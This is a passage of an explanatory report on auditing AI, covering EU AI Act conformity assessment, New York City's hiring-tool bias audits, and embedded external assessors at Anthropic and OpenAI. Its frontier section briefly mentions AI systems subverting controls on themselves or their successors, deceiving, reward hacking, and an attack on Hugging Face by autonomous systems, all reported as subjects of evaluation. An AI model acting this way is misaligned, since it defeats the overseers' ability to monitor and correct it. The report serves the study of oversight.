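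After approval, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically. The developer must let the notified body into the premises where staff design and test the AI, and the notified body may test certified systems again. Annex VII sets no frequency for the audits and doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

The omnibus strengthened the assessment of AI in regulated products, although most of its changes delay or simplify requirements. The original Act applied Annex VII's rules on data, tests and model access to these products, but not its rules on assessing and auditing the quality management system, which the omnibus added.

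### Who checks the notified bodies

A company that wants to become a notified body for AI applies to the notifying authority of its member state. The authority checks whether the company is independent of the developers it would assess and has enough people who understand AI. If so, it designates the company and informs the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

Designation gives a body the legal power to certify AI. Accreditation helps an applicant get designated but isn't compulsory. The applicant can present a certificate from the national accreditation body, which has already checked the applicant's competence. Without one, it has to give the authority other documents that prove its competence, and other states then have two months to object instead of two weeks.

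A notified body's designation also covers only certain types of product and technology. The omnibus added a list of codes for these types, with separate codes for AI that processes images, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A notified body might therefore be allowed to assess software that analyzes X-rays but not a chatbot for patients. Singapore's program limits its testers in a similar way.

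The omnibus created another arrangement for some systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work at once if the body does it badly. PIP was satisfied with TÜV Rheinland and had no reason to drop it. The arrangement will mostly apply to biometric systems, because it excludes regulated products.

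The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so notified bodies and developers need something more precise. The Commission asks two private European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonized standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A developer can use other methods but must then prove that they are good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption.

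For biometric systems, standards also affect who does the assessment. A developer needs a notified body while the relevant standards are missing. Once they are available, a developer that has applied them in full can assess its own system. Publishing the standards should make the rules clearer, but it will also let some developers of face recognition avoid an outside assessment.

Assessors also need guidance. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a 2024 European technical report looks at how the rules for certifying ordinary products could work for high-risk AI. The report identifies gaps in existing certification programs and discusses technical difficulties such as measuring AI performance.

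### The position in December 2026

Developers do not yet have to put high-risk AI systems through either procedure. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months and the requirements for regulated products by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on designating notified bodies began to apply |
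| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product assessors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date, other than those for public authorities, don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of its triage tool before August 2028, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without the new assessment. This gives companies a reason to launch early and could discourage them from improving old tools, though most AI software changes so often that the exemption may not last long.

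The main official reason for the delay was that the standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management systems for AI providers, while the rest were still in development.

This is probably the standard that circulated in draft as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, which describes quality as compliance with the legal requirements on providers. It can help a developer organize its work, but it doesn't cover the accuracy, data and oversight requirements that determine whether a biometric system can skip the notified body. If those requirements applied today, every provider of high-risk biometric AI would need an outside assessor.

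Indirect evidence suggests that few notified bodies, if any, hold a designation under the AI Act. Lawmakers gave the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems as another reason for the delay. They also took until July 2026 to publish the codes that applicants must use. In June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, still described its overview of national authorities as a work in progress.

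To fill the gap, the omnibus lets assessors already designated under product laws check the AI in those products, provided that their independence and competence have been confirmed. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself. Companies that have assessed medical devices for years will therefore probably be the first to assess medical AI. They know how to inspect a factory, but some may still have to hire people who can recognize a misleading test set.

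### Would the Act catch a developer like PIP?

Suppose the company that makes the triage tool tests it on records from 100 critically ill patients, and the tool identifies 70 of them. The company wants to report that it identifies 90 percent.

The simplest fraud is for the developer to write a false "90" in the test report. A notified body that ran the tool on the same records would discover this in an afternoon. But it might not run the tool, because Annex VII requires it to run tests only if the developer's own tests don't satisfy it. A well-presented false report could satisfy it, as PIP's records satisfied TÜV Rheinland for ten years.

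A more careful company would delete 22 of the 30 patients whom the tool missed. The tool would then catch 70 of 78, or about 90 percent, and the notified body would get the same figure if it repeated the test. To find the deletion, the notified body would have to ask the hospital how many patients' records it had supplied. If the hospital sent 100 and the test set has 78, the 22 missing records need an explanation. This is the same check as comparing PIP's gel invoices with its implants. Annex VII lets the notified body demand further evidence, so it allows this check but doesn't require it.

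The fraud closest to PIP's would be to submit a good model for assessment and then sell a worse one that costs less to run. An assessor could guard against this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. She would record the code during the assessment, then compare it with the code computed from the model on a hospital's computer. A single mismatch would reveal the swap, whereas she might need results from hundreds of patients to notice the drop in accuracy.

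This is harder if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company could show the assessor one model file and use another to serve hospitals. To detect this, the assessor would have to send test cases through an ordinary customer's account without telling the company which cases were tests, a procedure that Annex VII does not contain.

A medical AI company would at least face the unannounced audits that the EU introduced after PIP, because it also has to go through the medical device procedure. The notified body for a face recognition company has no duty to arrive unannounced. The loan software company in the earlier example has no notified body, so nobody outside the company would check its file before the product went on sale, even if the company had falsified it.

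After that, catching the fraud would be up to the market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products already on sale. They can inspect without notice, demand documents and data, and obtain products under a cover identity. In the PIP case, too, public inspectors found the silicone.

But those inspectors went to the factory after surgeons had reported ruptured implants, and AI failures are often harder to see. When a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, nothing on the nurse's screen shows that an alert is missing. A loan applicant rejected by faulty software may assume that her income was too low. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but they can report only the incidents that someone recognizes.

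The fines may not deter a small company much either. The maximum for giving a notified body false information is €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, and for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A company with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €100,000 for false information. It could be fined up to €300,000 for failing to meet the requirements themselves, and its managers could go to prison for fraud, as Mas did.

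Under the Act, a notified body that reran the tests would probably catch a medical AI company that crudely falsified its results. It would be less likely to catch one that trimmed its test data or swapped its model. A company that assesses itself could probably falsify its file for years before a customer, an employee or a journalist noticed.

Much of this weakness comes from the difference between "may" and "shall," which also decided the Schmitt case. The EU could require notified bodies to make surprise visits, trace test data to its source and check the model that customers use. The Commission can update Annex VII without new legislation, but only "in light of technical progress," and a duty to make surprise visits may not qualify.

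## New York City's hiring law: compulsory audits without accredited auditors

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells hiring software will assess its own product. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, has required employers since July 2023 to get an independent audit of certain hiring tools every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

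Supporters of accreditation often argue that a mandatory audit gives little assurance if nobody checks the auditors. New York City's hiring law is a good test of this argument because it requires audits, but nobody accredits the auditors.

### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion, but only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law can cover a tool that only screens résumés at the start, but not one that searches for people who haven't applied.

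An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the number of applicants in each group and the share of them the tool selected. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice explains how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

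The fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Fines can accrue daily, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They add that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

### The impact ratio

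Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 30 percent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group, so the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may discriminate, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.6, keep using the tool and comply with the audit law. It would still have to comply with other laws against discrimination, as the city points out in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

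The ratio can be unreliable when groups are small. One of the city's worked examples, for a tool that scores "culture fit," gives a ratio of 0.33 for a group of only 12 Asian women. Two more high scores would have raised it to 0.56. The city sets no standard for statistical significance. It lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which prevents some meaningless ratios but can leave the smallest groups without one.

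If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the required calculation can miss a disparity among those interviewed. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33.

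### Who may be an auditor

The city's rules require auditors to be independent. Anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool may not audit it. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

No similar rule covers competence. Auditors need no qualification, and the city doesn't approve them or keep a list of them. No one routinely reviews their work. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

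For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. The interviewees disagreed about an auditor's role. Some thought an auditor should only judge a tool, while others also advised the client on how to improve it. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to audit the tool because they considered it independent enough. The city's rule against employing the auditor seems to forbid this.

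Auditors found it harder to get data than to do the arithmetic. The law places duties on employers, but most employers lease their tools from vendors, who often hold the data. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. The city bans auditors from guessing, but interviewees said some auditors inferred both from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed half of its applicants were women.

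An auditor told the researchers that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." He said he would never do this, and his remark isn't evidence that anyone has, but a reader of the published summary would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from 31 organizations and 11 auditors.

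Some of the audits could not have detected bias. The city allows invented or borrowed "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16 percent of the reports used it. At least one auditor had a computer generate applicants' scores at random. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough of them the ratios between groups will be near 1 however biased the tool is.

Auditors also calculated the ratio differently from one another. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio that did. This was generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark.

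Missing data was the most common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool passes 50 percent of men and 45 percent of women (90 of 200), for a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the pass rate for women is actually 30 percent (90 of 300), and the ratio is 0.6.

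Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure dropped to 28 percent.

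A published ratio of 0.9 is therefore less reassuring than it seems, although none of this shows that the tools discriminate. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" when most of the applicants' data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues measured how many employers published anything. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might.

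| | Employers searched | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study doesn't show that about 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law, because an employer might not use such a tool or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. The law could cover one company and not another that uses the same software, if only the first gives the score more weight than any other factor. Each company decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how its managers weigh the score.

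Other explanations would be violations, such as an employer never having heard of the law or choosing not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The students may also have missed some documents, and they couldn't see notices that employers sent only by email. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about warehouses and restaurants.

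The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the fines. In the reports the Cornell team found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some employers do publish bad results, since 53 percent of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection included at least one ratio below 0.8.

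### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

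The department had reviewed the public disclosures of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that some of the 17 concerned the auditor's independence, and that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Because the companies weren't a random sample, the result can't show how many of the city's employers break the law. DCI sells these audits, so it has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

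The department otherwise waited for complaints. It received only two in two years, and the Comptroller's staff made just 12 calls when they tested the city's 311 hotline, according to an IT vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Of those calls, 75 percent never reached the department. A better hotline would have only a limited effect, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to call.

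The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because they can show how much weight a recruiter gives the score.

The department gained money and staff in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority and can issue subpoenas. If his subpoena power extends to Local Law 144, the department could ask an employer with no published audit how it uses its software, which the Cornell students couldn't do. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy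 emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

The law does not appear to have changed, and there is no sign that the city has begun to approve auditors. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed the Comptroller's audit as one of three developments that showed where state and local rules on AI in employment were heading.

The federal law that gives a low ratio much of its legal weight has become less secure. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces this law, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against hiring methods that exclude some groups without measuring what the job requires. State and city discrimination laws still apply.

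### What accredited auditors would have changed

New York's experience supports part of the argument for accreditation. An accreditation body that reviewed auditors' files could have suspended any auditor who guessed applicants' race from their names or tested a tool on random numbers. But many of the law's failures had little to do with the auditors.

| Problem in New York | Would accrediting auditors have fixed it? |
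|---|---|
| Auditors guessed applicants' race or sex | Mostly |
| Employers' own staff did the audit | Mostly, if the law accepted only accredited auditors |
| Auditors calculated the ratio differently | Yes, once somebody had chosen a single method |
| Vendors withheld data | Partly, because an auditor could refuse to finish but couldn't force the vendor |
| Applicants didn't state their race or sex | No, though auditors could report how far the ratio might change |
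| Employers decided that the law didn't cover them | No |
| Employers kept audits private | No, unless auditors had to report every audit to the city |
| The law set no minimum ratio | No |
| The department overlooked problems and complaints went astray | No |

Accreditation would also have needed a standard to judge the auditors against. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes criteria for these audits, but its authors perform such audits, and the city hasn't adopted the criteria. Without an agreed method, an accreditation body could check that an auditor followed his own procedure, but that procedure might be bad. Official approval doesn't guarantee a careful check either, since the notified body that certified PIP's breast implants was officially approved.

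The benefit is also limited. About 16 months after enforcement began, Gerchick and colleagues could find published audits from only 31 organizations. Better auditors would have improved those reports but would not have helped applicants at companies that published none.

Stricter auditors might have reduced the number of reports. They would probably charge more and find more low ratios, which would give employers more reason to decide that their tools aren't covered. An employer could do this without changing its software, by declaring that recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview.

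Before accrediting auditors, the city would need to stop employers from avoiding audits by deciding that their own tools are exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. That wouldn't catch employers that consider their tools exempt, but the city could also require them to file a short explanation of how they use the tool's score. The agency could then check a random sample of these explanations with the recruiters.

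## Frontier AI companies: proposals to accredit auditors, and the access they have now

New York City makes employers hire an auditor but doesn't check whether the auditor is competent. Nobody accredits auditors at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, either, and outside assessors mostly get access because the company agrees to it. Some of them see far more than an auditor of hiring software does. Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked at Anthropic with access to unpublished data and to the people who build its models.

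### What a frontier audit would cover

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that members of an accredited profession carry out this kind of visit. In a frontier audit, as they define it, an outsider rigorously checks what a frontier developer claims about safety and security, and also judges the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep but secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

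The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can pass every test and still do harm. Thieves might copy it, or the company's staff might use a more dangerous, unreleased version. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly checks that a company follows criteria it wrote for itself. A frontier auditor could choose her own measures, and would also compare the company's conduct with its published safety policies, the law and industry best practice.

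### Four levels of assurance

Some audits are much more thorough than others, so Brundage and colleagues would label each one with an AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | What the auditor can say | Who should have such an audit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | Frontier developers in general, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with deeper access and less reliance on its word | The most advanced developers, in the near term |
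| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |

AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when the scale was proposed. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP would rank near the bottom of any such scale. An AAL-4 audit would have to rule out deception like PIP's, such as a company showing the auditor one model and selling customers another.

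The labels would help an insurer or a government buyer who knows what they mean. A less careful customer may notice only that somebody audited the company, as happens with ISO certificates.

### Who would accredit the auditors

The proposal has two parts. Organizations that evaluate AI would first set up their own program to accredit firms, in the international-standards sense. It would have several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties, so a firm might qualify to test whether a model helps hackers but not to inspect an AI company's computer security.

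Lawmakers would also create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, but the government would approve its standards.

Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The plan is least developed on payment. Brundage and colleagues want the field to explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Medicare hasn't solved that problem for hospital accreditors either.

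To protect secrets, they suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize material too sensitive to hand over. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report.

Auditors may also face legal trouble for what they do or what they miss. The paper recommends "safe harbors," legal protections for good-faith research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established practice. It adds that these protections must not leave a liability gap. This condition matters because an auditor with full immunity would not face the kind of damages that French courts have been willing to consider against a careless certifier.

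Some of the nearly 50 co-authors work for Apollo Research, METR or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. These co-authors have an interest in a larger market for audits and in rules that suit their methods, but they also know better than most people what companies refuse to show auditors.

### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR had already tried a company-wide assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes.

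In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" for evaluators embedded in the company, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

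The first result came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, models could improve faster than anyone can check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews over 11 weeks and examined data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

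That is much deeper evidence than the Joint Commission or URAC collects. It was still a small job, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Outside testing can also find faults in how a company supervises its own AI, as when METR found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring in 2026.

But readers of the November assessment can't check much of its reasoning, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and describe in general terms what was missing.

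An earlier review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. However, these METR reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had no trade secrets from interviews or raw data to disclose.

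*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. This is an improvement, because a company that can block a report can also hide that the report existed. But the two cases suggest that the more an assessor sees, the more of her evidence the company has reason to remove, and the more the public has to take her conclusions on trust. Accreditation would be most useful in this situation, where readers can't check the evidence and have to judge the assessor instead.

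### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Each has a narrower task than Altman's promise implied.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anybody would notice. METR will search the records of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking," in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

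Goodfire studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks a lot like contract work. In ISO/IEC's terms, Goodfire might be closer to a consultant than an independent third party, even if its work makes OpenAI's models safer.

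Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

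OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, but it didn't need one to keep a promise about access. The better argument for caution is that Slack holds trade secrets and private remarks by staff who never agreed to an audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

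The rule on conversations could matter even more than the rule on access. Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs. Without access to those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so in its report and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

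The engineer might be wrong, which is a decent reason for this rule. But the rule also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that helps an outsider find things she didn't know to ask about.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can stop the work

The published terms allow a fairly close comparison of two of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
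| Who pays | METR took no payment; Anthropic gave it free use of AI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
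| What the assessor may disclose | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on the missing evidence | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| How it ends | Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, according to one critic | The pilot lasts six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

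Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the point about authority still holds. A bank can't expel its government supervisors, whereas Anthropic could expel METR, though doing so after promising it access would bring bad publicity and perhaps anger from Anthropic's own employees. This kind of pressure makes the Forest Stewardship Council's sanctions work, but it depends on people continuing to pay attention.

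Transluce has a somewhat better route for complaints. If OpenAI refuses it access or cuts too much from its report, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the complete report, including anything left out of the public version. OpenAI still decides each request for more access.

Refusing payment avoids one conflict of interest, but it limits how much work a nonprofit can take on. Anthropic has taken the opposite approach with Accenture, a large consultancy. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic announced in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion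 in evaluation over five years.

Anthropic also believes evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture has many other clients, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a report that frightened those businesses would hurt its sales. It would still have that interest in AI adoption if a pooled fund, rather than Anthropic, paid for its evaluations.

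### A certificate in return for legal protection

None of these assessors has a government license. SB 813, a California bill introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have created licensed ones. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would have approved private verifiers, and AI developers could have volunteered for certification. Certified developers would have had a defense if they were sued over injuries or property damage.

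Protection from lawsuits could persuade a large AI company to open its files, even though it doesn't depend on a payer like Medicare. Private verifiers could also hire specialists and revise their tests faster than a state agency could.

The main objection is that developers would choose, and presumably pay, their own verifiers. If one verifier requires a month of testing and another requires a week, and both certificates give the same defense in court, most developers will prefer the verifier that requires a week. Verifiers could also come to share the industry's outlook, as often happens to people who work closely with a few companies. In either case, an injured person who sued would have to overcome a certificate the developer had not earned.

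The standard reply is that the state can revoke a lenient verifier's license. The verifier would lose its business, and its clients could lose their protection too, so developers would have a reason to avoid a verifier with a bad reputation. This works only if the attorney general's office can tell that a verifier is lenient before an accident reveals it. New York's enforcement staff missed most of the problems in hiring audits, which are much simpler than a frontier audit would be.

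Legal protection could also depend on more than the certificate. A court might, for example, refuse the defense to a developer that had withheld test results from its verifier. The safe harbors that Brundage and colleagues recommend avoid much of this difficulty because they protect researchers and auditors. To bring developers in, the paper suggests that governments require audits of the AI they buy and require their frontier AI suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. These incentives reward audits without weakening the legal claims of people whom AI might harm.

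California did not enact SB 813 in 2025. As of December 2026, no state-licensed verifier appears to be working inside a frontier company. Anthropic said in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

### What the federal government can see before a release

The federal government has taken a different route that involves no accredited auditor. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models,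 which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request.

Unlike METR, the government can therefore keep a model off the market, but it is less open about its methods than the private assessors are. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not release information about the framework. A hospital or an insurer can at least read METR's conclusions and its account of what Anthropic removed.

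Examining the model in its last 30 days also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks, such as a model interfering with the training of its successor, arise while a company is still using the model internally, long before release. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo sells evaluation and wants to be an embedded evaluator, but that interest doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

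### Models that change and methods that haven't settled

Even an auditor with complete access would have trouble producing findings that stay accurate, because a developer can retrain a model, change its instructions or connect it to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading "within days or weeks." Transluce's pilot takes six weeks, so a finding from its first week could be out of date before the report appears.

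Their remedy is to attach conditions to each finding, such as the version of the model and the safeguards around it, and to let the finding lapse when a condition no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or accident, and monitor the rest automatically. This is more sensible than a certificate that lasts three years. But the auditor would need to know about each change, and would depend on the company for much of that information.

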